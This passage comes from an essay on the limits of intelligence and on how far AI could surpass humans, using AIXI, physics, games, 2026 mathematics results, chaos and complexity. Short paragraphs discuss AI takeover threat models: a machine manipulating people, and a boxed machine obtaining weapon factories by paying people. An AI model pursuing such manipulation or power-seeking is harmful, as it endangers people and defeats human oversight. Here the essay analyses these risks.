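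Of the three claims about what is possible, Thorstad's argument mainly concerns the one about vastly superhuman machines. It makes rapid progress to that level less likely, but doesn't rule out reaching it slowly. The argument is much weaker against modestly superhuman machines. Thorstad says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

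### What a maximum would be

A growth curve can level off without telling anyone what perfect intelligence would be. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave one answer by turning their definition of intelligence into a formula. They consider an agent, which can be a person or a machine, in an environment that responds to its actions and sometimes gives it a reward. The environment also fixes the goal, since it determines which actions earn rewards. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. An agent's score is

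Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ whose rules a computer could calculate, including rules that involve chance. V is the reward that agent π can expect to earn in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 in them would score about 0.116, and a perfect agent about 0.157. The actual measure sums over infinitely many environments, but the weights never add up to more than 1, so no agent can score above 1.

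Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight in their measure because an intelligent reasoner prefers simple explanations. Most people who see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent also scores higher if it does well in many different environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have worked in the past would score higher.

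AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Genewein and colleagues place it above any superintelligence, as the theoretical endpoint. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and treats the simpler ones as more likely. It then works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. It would have to know which programs eventually finish running, and Turing proved that no general method can determine this. Even if K were known, there would be far too many possible futures to examine. Genewein and colleagues note that programs can approximate AIXI, and do so more closely with more computing power, though the simplest ones need enormous increases in power for small improvements. In theory, then, machines could keep improving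 forever on a scale that has a maximum without ever reaching it.

Even AIXI, which has the highest possible intelligence, would sometimes fail, because making the best use of the available evidence can still lead to the wrong choice. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Each time the player says "yes", they win the note. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player says "yes" again, and the stranger shoots them, as he had planned from the start. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might have said "no" and survived.

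Whether intelligence looks finite or infinite also depends on the scale. Replacing a score I between 0 and 1 with 1/(1 − I) turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100, and a perfect score into infinity, without making the machine any better. Ord gives a practical example. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right makes a mistake about once in every 100 tasks, and a system that gets everything right has an infinite average time between mistakes. A perfect tic-tac-toe program already has an infinite average time between mistakes, but it can only draw against a child who plays carefully.

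Similarly, a chess player who was certain to win every game against Carlsen would need an infinitely high rating under the Elo formula, though perfect chess would still consist of ordinary legal moves. Ord warns that the same could happen with time horizons, a popular measure of AI progress based on how long a task would take a person. A system that never failed at a certain kind of computer work could have an infinite time horizon and still lack abilities such as creativity.

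Even if each task has a maximum score, there can also always be larger tasks. Legg and Hutter remark that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and that however far ahead one looks, some task requires looking further. Their total score across environments stays finite only because the weights shrink as environments become more complex.

The formula does not show whether people score close to the maximum or far below it. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but find it hard to say how well a person would do in more complex ones, since much of the human brain is specialized for handling information from the senses. They say it is difficult to know without experiments whether humans would score any higher than some machine learning programs.

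The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in the formal version, on a reference computer. If one language describes chess in 20 fewer bits than another, chess gets about a million times more weight in the first language. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this choice matters so much that the score is "entirely subjective", and that with a bad choice even AIXI can behave very badly. This undermines the formula as a way of ranking people and machines, but the score still has a maximum because the weights add up to at most 1 in every language.

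### Physical limits and lower ceilings

AIXI has unlimited computing power, but real machines need energy, space and time. Physics sets limits on all of these:

- **Energy.** At room temperature, an operation that irreversibly changes a bit uses at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This is Landauer's limit, and current processors use far more, according to *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026). A data center that draws one gigawatt could perform at most about 3 × 10²⁹ such operations per second.
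- **Memory and speed.** A region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information, a result known as the Bekenstein bound. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that one kilogram of matter in a volume of one liter can store at most about 10³¹ bits and perform about 10⁵¹ operations per second.
- **The universe as a whole.** It can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations on 10¹²⁰ bits since it began, according to *Natural Intelligence* (2025).

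These figures rule out the infinite speed series, but only at a very late stage. A current AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Its speed would have to double about 120 times to reach Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter, and nobody knows how to build anything that comes close. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) includes both limits of this kind and more ordinary ones, such as a building's power supply and cooling, in a model of self-improving AI. In that model, power and cooling limit how fast the system can compute, and so how fast it can improve.

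Genewein and colleagues list several more physical limits, including the speed of light and the time it takes to run experiments, but they concede that it is hard to tell from the list whether a superintelligence could reach particular achievements, such as curing aging.

Machines could also stop improving long before they reach the limits of physics. Ord distinguishes six kinds of ceiling, roughly from the highest to the lowest:

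1. **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unfair game and might be unable to predict a chaotic system.
2. **Available resources.** The best possible machine would still have only so much matter and energy. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and reaching the others would take a long time.
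3. **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
4. **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power.
5. **Training data.** The data may lack information that a system needs to learn certain skills, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words.
6. **An earlier stall.** The first AI in the series may have weaknesses that stop progress before any of the other limits matter.

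In practice, an intelligence explosion would stop at the lowest of these ceilings. Two explosions that began with different systems might therefore end at different levels, and either could end well short of perfection. Ord complains that people discussing an intelligence explosion sometimes tacitly assume it would stop only at the highest ceiling, and then treat the resulting machine as omniscient or perfectly rational.

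The highest ceiling is permanent, but the lower ones may not be. Engineers could replace silicon with another material or neural networks with another method, and experiments could supply missing data. If AI systems stopped improving at about the human level because they had learned all they could from human writing, that would be the limit of one way of building them. It would matter a great deal for predictions about the next ten years, but it would not show that a more intelligent machine was impossible.

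Even if intelligence has an ultimate limit, we can't infer from this that the limit is close to the human level. The speed of light is finite, for example, but light is some 15 million times as fast as a galloping horse. The existence of a limit therefore doesn't support Kelly's suggestion that humans may already be at it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes that there are real limits to prediction, but that in practice they do not seem to impose much of an upper bound on what AI could do.

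## How much room there is above human ability

Nobody can measure the ceiling on intelligence directly. The evidence that it lies well above humans is mostly indirect and comes from evolution, biology and the differences between people. Machines have already passed the best human in a few fields, which is direct evidence, but only for those fields.

### The first species to build a civilization

It would be a remarkable coincidence if human intelligence were the highest possible. Life on Earth is almost four billion years old, and our species is only about 300,000 years old. Chalmers thought it "would be surprising if evolution happened to have recently hit" an upper bound.

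Bostrom gave a reason to expect the opposite. A species needs some minimum of intelligence to start a technological civilization. The first species to reach that minimum will start one, and from then on culture changes far faster than genes. People went from the first farms to spacecraft in about 12,000 years, or some 500 generations, too short a time for natural selection to have raised their intelligence by much. The species that starts a civilization is therefore likely to be only just intelligent enough to do so. Bostrom thought humans were probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*).

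Bostrom's argument places humans just above the minimum intelligence needed for a technological civilization. It supports a much higher maximum only because there is no obvious reason for the two levels to be close together. The timing of human development is also a problem for his argument. Skulls from about 300,000 years ago held brains of roughly modern size, but people began farming only in the last 12,000 years. For most of their history, people may have been intelligent enough but lacked something else, such as a stable climate or a large stock of inherited techniques. Natural selection also did not produce much larger brains in more than 10,000 generations, so human intelligence may have leveled off.

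Chalmers considered a version of this objection, that humans are at a local maximum, meaning that every small change to the human brain might make it worse even though much better minds are possible. He replied that intelligence can vary in so many ways that some path of small improvements probably remains, and that designers can skip the worse designs in between if they see a better one. The second reply is stronger, because every intermediate animal in evolution has to survive and breed, whereas an engineer can discard a hundred prototypes that do not work.

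Natural selection could also explain a plateau in human intelligence. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay replying to Kelly, points out that natural selection favored people who had children and got on with their group, which takes different skills from physics or engineering. Someone likable could often borrow a clever neighbor's ideas without the burden of a bigger brain. If human intelligence did level off, it did so where the burdens of extra intelligence began to outweigh its benefits for our ancestors, and greater intelligence could still have been possible.

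In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) objects that forecasts of runaway machine intelligence treat the human level as a tipping point. He argues that Copernicus and Darwin should have taught people that they are not special, and he sees human intelligence as one point on a spectrum, further along than the cockroach and the mouse.

Walsh aims this complaint at people who expect an intelligence explosion, but it counts equally against Kelly. If nothing special happens at the human level, it would be odd for intelligence to reach its limit there. Walsh agrees that there is no reason to suppose humans are at or near the limit, but he sees just as little reason to think the limit must be far above us.

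Copernican modesty about our place cannot settle how much room there is above human ability, because it gives no basis for choosing a range of possible ceilings. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that the best humans are at 100 and modestly superhuman machines begin at 120. If the ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 1,000, the chance that it is below 120 is about 2%. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, the chance is 20%.

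Yampolskiy (2017) replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that some experts do have a reason to think the human level is special. According to a widely accepted principle, the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper could calculate anything that any computer can. On this view, a more intelligent mind could reach no answer that people couldn't eventually reach too. But nobody has unlimited time and paper, so speed still matters. Yampolskiy mentions the Intel 286, a 1980s chip that is too slow to recognize live speech, though faster chips can. Similarly, a person could in principle work through a chess program's calculations by hand, but would run out of time before making the first move.

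### Skulls, energy and slow neurons

*There are no free lunches* lists some of the limits that the human body places on the brain. A baby's head must pass through a birth canal that cannot get much wider in an animal that walks upright. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy and gives off heat. Smaller, more tightly packed neurons seem to handle complex information better, but those in the human cortex are already close to the size at which they start to fire at random. In a much larger brain, signals would take too long to travel between parts.

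A computer in a warehouse has none of these problems, or has them at a very different scale. As Bostrom remarked on the website Edge in 2009, human brain power is not a constant of nature like the speed of light. His 2014 book made three comparisons, which Bensinger quotes in his reply to Davis for MIRI:

- Light travels more than a million times as fast as signals in the brain.
- A signal between neurons gives off more than a million times as much heat as the laws of thermodynamics require.
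- Transistors switch more than a million times as often as neurons fire.

Bostrom also listed advantages other than speed. Engineers can copy a program, edit it, add memory to it or transfer knowledge between programs. A hospital cannot copy a surgeon's skills into a trainee. Bensinger thinks evolution could hardly have produced such features, so their absence from nature is weak evidence that they are impossible.

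Davis objected that elephants have far larger brains than mice but are not superintelligent by comparison, and that squirrels are much faster than turtles but do not rule over them. Bensinger replied that the advantages in Bostrom's list are far larger than any difference between elephants and mice. He is right about the size, but making a component a million times better does not make the whole system a million times more able. Bostrom's hardware comparisons show that much better hardware than the brain is possible. They do not show how much better it could think, because that depends on the software.

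### Whether the brain is already near its limit

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, disputed even the hardware argument. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he estimated how much energy the brain should need for its work, starting from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. A switch that used so little energy would give the wrong result about half the time, so he put the energy needed for a reliable bit at about fifty times that limit.

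Most of the brain is wiring, and Cannell treated a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometer long, each of which uses energy to pass a bit along. He estimated that the wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt, and that the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass on signals, need about the same. The whole brain runs on about 10 watts. If he is right, the brain's energy efficiency could improve somewhat, but by far less than a factor of a million.

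Cannell explained the slowness of neurons in the same way. A machine that worked like the brain but a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts. One a million times faster would need 10 megawatts, enough to make a head-sized machine hotter than the surface of the sun. He concluded that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with the same power, cooling and experience.

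If Cannell is right, engineers who match the brain will already have made most of the improvements that physics allows in ordinary computers, whereas Bostrom's view leaves room for a further millionfold improvement.

Critics disputed nearly every step of the calculation. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that Cannell mistook the difficulties of present engineering for laws of physics. A machine can in principle recover most of the energy it uses to represent a bit, and moving a bit need not use any energy, as when a hard drive drifts through space. Cannell had estimated that multiplying two eight-bit numbers the way the brain does takes about 6,000 electronvolts. The reply puts the physical minimum at 0.32 electronvolts, almost 20,000 times less.

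The *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports on a prize contest on the question that drew more than a hundred comments. One winning entry tested Cannell's figure for heat loss in wires against a commercially available cable. Over 100 meters, the cable loses roughly 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, while Cannell's supposed minimum was about 10. The organizer, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more skeptical because of the contest, though he still thought many of the points about design trade-offs were sensible. He described himself as a layman, so his verdict should not count for much, and the cable comparison is stronger evidence.

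In the discussion, Cannell explained that he had meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy in each bit, as brains and present chips do. He considers the alternatives a long way off and possibly never practical at room temperature. He also said he does not believe that humans are close to the highest possible intelligence.

Even if the brain is as energy-efficient as any ordinary computer could be, that only limits what a machine can do with 10 watts, the power a human body can spare for a brain. A data center that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as 100 million brains. In his post, Cannell sets aside the efficiency of the methods people use to think, and concedes that the brain is very inefficient at tasks it did not evolve for, such as multiplying large numbers. Finding a proof or designing a drug may be more like multiplying large numbers than like recognizing a face,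 which the brain did evolve to do.

### From an average person to Einstein

Yudkowsky argued that a village idiot and Einstein would be at almost the same point on a scale of intelligence that also included mice and chimpanzees, and that nothing would suggest the scale stopped just past Einstein. People tend to picture the two men at opposite ends of the scale, which he considered parochial. Bostrom repeated the comparison in *Superintelligence* and thought the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence would probably be larger than the gap between the two men.

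Anatomy supports Yudkowsky, since all human brains have the same general plan and a similar size, while a chimpanzee's is about a third as large. But people with similar brains can perform very differently. In chess, a beginner rated 1000 is 1,882 points below Carlsen at his peak, and the best programs are about 700 points above him. On that scale, the human range is more than twice as wide as the known gap above it. Computers also took a long time to cross that range. A program called Mac Hack played like an ordinary amateur in a human tournament in 1967, and Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until thirty years later.

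Both observations can be true, since a small difference in brains may cause a large difference in what people achieve. If so, there is reason to expect more from small improvements above the human level too. Davis objected that nobody knows what made Einstein more intelligent than the village idiot, so nobody can say how hard the next step would be. Bensinger answered that if a random shuffling of genes can produce an Einstein in one generation, deliberate design should be able to do much more. This understates the difficulty, because Einstein was among the best results of billions of shuffles.

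In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how much deliberate selection could raise intelligence if parents used a genetic test to choose among embryos created by in vitro fertilization. They assumed that the test can detect genetic differences in intelligence with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos of the same parents. The expected gain is then 7.5 points times the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo in the group usually exceeds the average.

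| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

The gains from choosing among more embryos shrink quickly, and going from 100 embryos to 1,000 adds only 5.5 IQ points. Repeating the selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory would add more. Shulman and Bostrom thought that five rounds of choosing the best of ten might add as many as 65 points.

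There are good reasons not to extrapolate from these figures to an IQ of 300 or 1,000. The figures assume a far better genetic test than anyone had. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that selecting embryos with the tests then available would add only about 2.5 IQ points. Shulman and Bostrom also add up the effects of many genes as if each worked independently, but researchers can check this only in people who exist, none of whom has close to all the favorable variants. Because IQ only ranks people against one another, a score of 300 would mean as little as Bostrom's imaginary 6,455.

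Chicken farming is a useful comparison because breeders kept selecting for faster growth. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from a 1957 breeding line and a 2005 commercial line on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 chickens weighed 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 chickens weighed 4.2. Breeders had gone far beyond the original range using mostly genes that were already in the flock. Fast-growing chickens also suffer from weak legs and failing hearts, problems that a calculation of expected gains leaves out.

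The embryo figures therefore make it likely, though the evidence is modest, that a human body could hold a better brain than anyone has yet had. We can infer little from them about machines, which do not inherit human genes and need not be limited by them.

### Chess and Go

Games give the cleanest measurements, because they have fixed rules and a winner. The Elo system predicts a player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

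expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A player rated 200 points below an opponent should score 24%, and one rated 400 points below should score 9%. Every 400 points added to the gap divides the weaker player's odds by ten.

People had studied chess for centuries, with libraries of theory and large prizes, and the best of them were still some 700 rating points below what proved possible. The limit may not be much higher than that. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev and colleagues had DeepMind's program AlphaZero play against itself. At about one second per move, 88% of the games were draws, and at about a minute per move, 98% were. Organizers of computer championships now make the programs start from lopsided openings because nearly every game would otherwise be drawn.

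If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, there is little left to gain against the top programs. A perfect player that beat today's best program in one game out of ten and drew the rest would score 55%, a lead of only 35 rating points. Its lead could be larger against weaker opponents, because a perfect player that also understood human weaknesses might set more effective traps for them. Even so, the best possible player would probably be rated hundreds of points above Carlsen rather than thousands.

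In Go the gap is wider. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the earlier version that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the time. Its rating eventually reached 5,185, when the best humans were at about 3,700. A difference of 1,500 points would imply that the human wins less than one game in 5,000, but this figure is shaky because it rests mainly on games between programs.

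More practice does not fully explain such results. Cannell estimates that AlphaZero matched human champions at Go after about 40,000 games, roughly the number a professional plays in ten years of training, although it examined far more imaginary positions per move than a human does.

Go also shows that a program can be far better than humans on average and still have a weakness they can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than any human. They found that KataGo often fails to detect when an opponent is slowly surrounding one of its groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer. KataGo would still have beaten almost anyone who did not know the technique.

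Some games leave hardly any room above the best human play. Computer scientists solved checkers in 2007, showing that perfect play leads to a draw, and Yampolskiy gives it as an example of a problem where no further improvement is possible. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, lost fewer than ten games in a career of about 45 years, so even a perfect player could have done only slightly better. Kelly asked why humans could not be at the maximum, and in checkers Tinsley was very close to it.

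### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is harder to dismiss than games. A skeptic can reasonably say that games are artificial and that nobody evolved to play them, but mathematics is one of the main things people have in mind when they talk about human genius.

Until recently, AI's results in mathematics gave little evidence about how much room there is above human ability. In 2025, mathematicians tried a Google DeepMind system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said an expert might have obtained any one of these results with a few months of work.

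In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that it was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, to be solved.

In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly, such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links. The proof implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method can do it. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson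 reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

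The people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records how different teams' checking programs accepted the proof.

In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The conjecture was that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed spaces that match the sphere continuously but not smoothly.

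The Riemann hypothesis is unusual because mathematicians could measure partial progress on it. Those who could not prove that all the zeros lie on the critical line tried to prove that some fraction of them do. Brian Conrey reached 40% in 1989, and three more decades of work raised the figure to a little under 42%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but raised the proven fraction to 67.2%. By late November it was 100%. People had been stuck at less than half of the maximum on a problem that many of the best mathematicians had badly wanted to solve.

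Kelly's suggestion that humans might be at the maximum is therefore wrong for research mathematics, at least if human ability means the best that people had managed without such machines. The machines learned from centuries of human mathematics, though, and Alpöge worked alongside Claude. The results also don't show that people could never have solved these problems. Perhaps somebody would have proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2080, in which case the gap was in speed.

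It is unclear from the proof what kind of superiority produced it. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to turn it into ordinary mathematical prose and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading that many pages at ten a day would take 68 years. The proof may contain a few deep ideas that people can extract and teach, and the Lean and Mathlib communities say they look forward to explanations of what is new in it. It may instead have needed more patient casework than any person could do in a lifetime. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is better evidence of deeper insight, because a specialist has looked at its central construction and found it new.

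Mathematics suits machines unusually well, so we can't infer from it how much headroom other fields have. A proof needs no laboratory, and a program such as Lean can check it within minutes or hours. A system can therefore make a million failed attempts and learn from each. A drug designer has to wait months or years to find out whether a drug works in patients. Someone planning a peace settlement gets only one attempt, and no program can check afterward whether a better plan existed.

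## Tasks where more intelligence helps little

Mathematics and Go turned out to have a lot of room to improve on the best humans, but many tasks have little or none. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, uses three games to illustrate three kinds of task. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, while the best chess programs play far better than people. In pinball, no human or machine can plan a shot in which the ball bounces more than a few times before it comes back, because its path soon becomes unpredictable.

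Tic-tac-toe and pinball both leave a superintelligence little room to do better, for opposite reasons. Few important problems are as easy as tic-tac-toe, so skeptics who think superintelligence would not matter much have to argue that the important problems are like pinball.

### Twelve bounces of pinball

Heninger (2023) worked out how far ahead anyone could predict a simplified game. Three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimeters, stand in a triangle with 5-centimeter gaps between them. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces between the disks without slowing down. The player tries to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible.

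Suppose the ball reaches a disk a tiny distance e to one side of the intended spot. Because the disk is curved, the surface there is tilted by an extra angle of at least e/R, where R is the disk's radius. A bounce doubles the effect of a tilt, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least 2e/R. After crossing the gap L to the next disk, it is off course by at least

(2L/R) × e = (2 × 5 ÷ 2) × e = 5e

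Each further bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so after N bounces it is at least 5^N times its original size. Twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5^12, or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a meter, then grows to at least 2.4 centimeters, and a ball aimed at the middle of a disk may miss it.

| Error at the start | Bounces until the error exceeds a disk's radius |
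|---|---|
| 0.1 millimeters (about a hair's width) | 4 |
| 0.1 micrometers (a thousand times smaller) | 8 |
| 0.1 nanometers (about an atom's width) | 12 |

A thousandfold improvement in aim therefore makes only about four more bounces predictable, and twelve bounces is close to the most that physics allows. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width would make its speed and direction less certain, so the prediction would fail about as soon.

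More intelligence would not help a player predict the ball's bounces, because the calculation is already easy. Anyone who knew exactly where the ball started could trace its path with a ruler and compass. The player doesn't know the exact starting point, and thinking harder can't reveal it. A superintelligence that built better cameras and a more precise board might predict eight bounces where people manage four, but it could not predict twenty.

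In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson point out that better measurements of these systems bring only logarithmic returns, so each tenfold improvement extends the forecast by the same amount.

### Weather and people

Weather is the standard example of chaos outside games. In 2023, Heninger and Johnson put the limit of detailed forecasts at about 10 days. They wrote that beyond that, a simulation of the atmosphere does worse than a guess based on past weather for the same place and time of year. Other estimates are two weeks or more, but the exact limit matters less than how hard it is to extend. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measurements twice as accurate would add two days to the forecast, and adding a month would take measurements about 33,000 times as accurate.

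Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Chicago on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Some chaotic systems also change too slowly for the chaos to matter. AI Impacts suggests that the flow of rock deep in the Earth may be chaotic, but over periods of 100,000 years or more. Apart from any chaos, earthquakes are hard to predict partly because nobody can measure what is happening inside a fault, and better instruments might help with that.

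The most important case is the human brain, whose neurons can behave chaotically. When they do, small differences typically grow large in less than a second. AI Impacts concludes that even the most exact copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second, for whatever parts of behavior depend on this chaos. If so, a machine could not manipulate someone by testing a million sentences on a perfect copy of them and then saying the one that worked.

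It is unclear how much of human behavior this covers. Most people who hear a fire alarm leave the building, and a shopkeeper can expect regular customers to return without knowing anything about their brains. AI Impacts accepts that much behavior is predictable, because the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic, or the chaos may average out. People can also predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. The argument therefore rules out exact prediction of a particular person's every thought, but manipulators seldom need that, since con artists do well with tricks that work on one person in fifty.

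### Plans that need no long prediction

People build dams and run airlines even though the weather and other people are hard to predict, so chaos doesn't prevent all achievement. It would make superintelligence harmless only if people had already found nearly all the regularities that anyone could use. Nobody has shown that they have, and it would be surprising, since science keeps finding more.

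One way to cope with chaos is to correct errors before they grow. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. If a pinball player could nudge the ball back to within 0.1 millimeters of its course after every bounce, the error would grow to about half a millimeter before each correction, and the ball could stay between the disks for a thousand bounces. Cyclists stay upright in gusty wind the same way, without predicting the gusts.

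Another way is to avoid the chaos. Heninger describes how professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still and then send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it safely. They win by staying away from the parts of the board that nobody can predict. (He finds the result rather boring to watch.)

Steering a system requires continual contact with it. Someone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their methods every day, as AI Impacts notes, and would lose control soon after stopping. A machine that had to keep intervening would also give people more chances to notice and stop it.

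Chaos rules out some of the more extravagant stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes one in which a machine locked in a box says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain. But the case for concern does not depend on stories like this, because a machine could get a factory by paying someone to build it, and correct the plan if the builder ran late.

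### Problems that grow exponentially harder

Some problems are hard even when all the relevant facts are known. A salesman with a perfect map may still be unable to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible trips, and with 20 there are about 60 million billion. Cleverer methods avoid checking every trip, but even with the best known ones, the work in the worst case roughly doubles with each added city. At that rate, a machine a million times faster could handle only about 20 more cities in the same time. Computational complexity is the study of how quickly the work grows as problems get larger.

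The writer Ramez Naam argued that complexity makes an intelligence explosion unlikely. He pointed out that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still find it hard to simulate molecules. He reasoned that if designing minds is similar, doubling a machine's intelligence might take four times the work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a new AI only about 70% as intelligent as itself.

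Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could do better than 70% by copying itself. His main reply is that theorems about complexity usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases of a problem, while people and machines usually need good answers to ordinary cases. For example, by 2007, programs had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities and towns around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, which is less than 500 meters extra on a trip of 1,000 kilometers.

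Protein folding, another of Naam's examples, shows that an approximate method can avoid a hard problem. Calculating a protein's shape from the laws of physics takes an enormous amount of computation. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes accurately using patterns it had learned from proteins whose shapes were already known.

Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, such as one machine running a thousand times as fast as another. This makes sense for comparing methods on ever larger problems, but in a contest between two reasoners the constant factor may decide who wins. A machine that can handle 20 more cities than people can has a small advantage if people can manage 1,000, but it can solve problems three times as large if people can manage only 10.

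Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, remarks that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not efficient solutions to every hard problem.

Approximation isn't always so easy. The Unique Games proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 implies that, for many problems, almost certainly no fast method can guarantee even slightly better answers than the standard approximations do. This limit applies only to the worst case, so typical cases may be much easier. Branwen is right that complexity shows, at most, that neither people nor machines are all-powerful. We can infer very little from it about how much better than people a machine could be.

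### Whether intelligence matters less for long-term goals

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, including software engineering and hacking. But they expect its advantage to be much smaller in jobs that require long-term strategy, such as running a company or a country, because the results depend on many people over many years. They argue that, because of chaos, nobody can predict these results better than simple rules of thumb do past some point, and following those rules takes only limited skill.

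Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. They think the second firm would have no great advantage. Both firms have AI engineers, who produce work that people can check, such as a program or a bridge design. The AI executive would add only long-term strategies too complicated to explain, and Barak and Edelman see almost no evidence that such strategies work outside games.

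As evidence about people, they cite intelligence scores from Swedish army entrance tests, which other researchers had matched to men's later occupations. The scores average about 5.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
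| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
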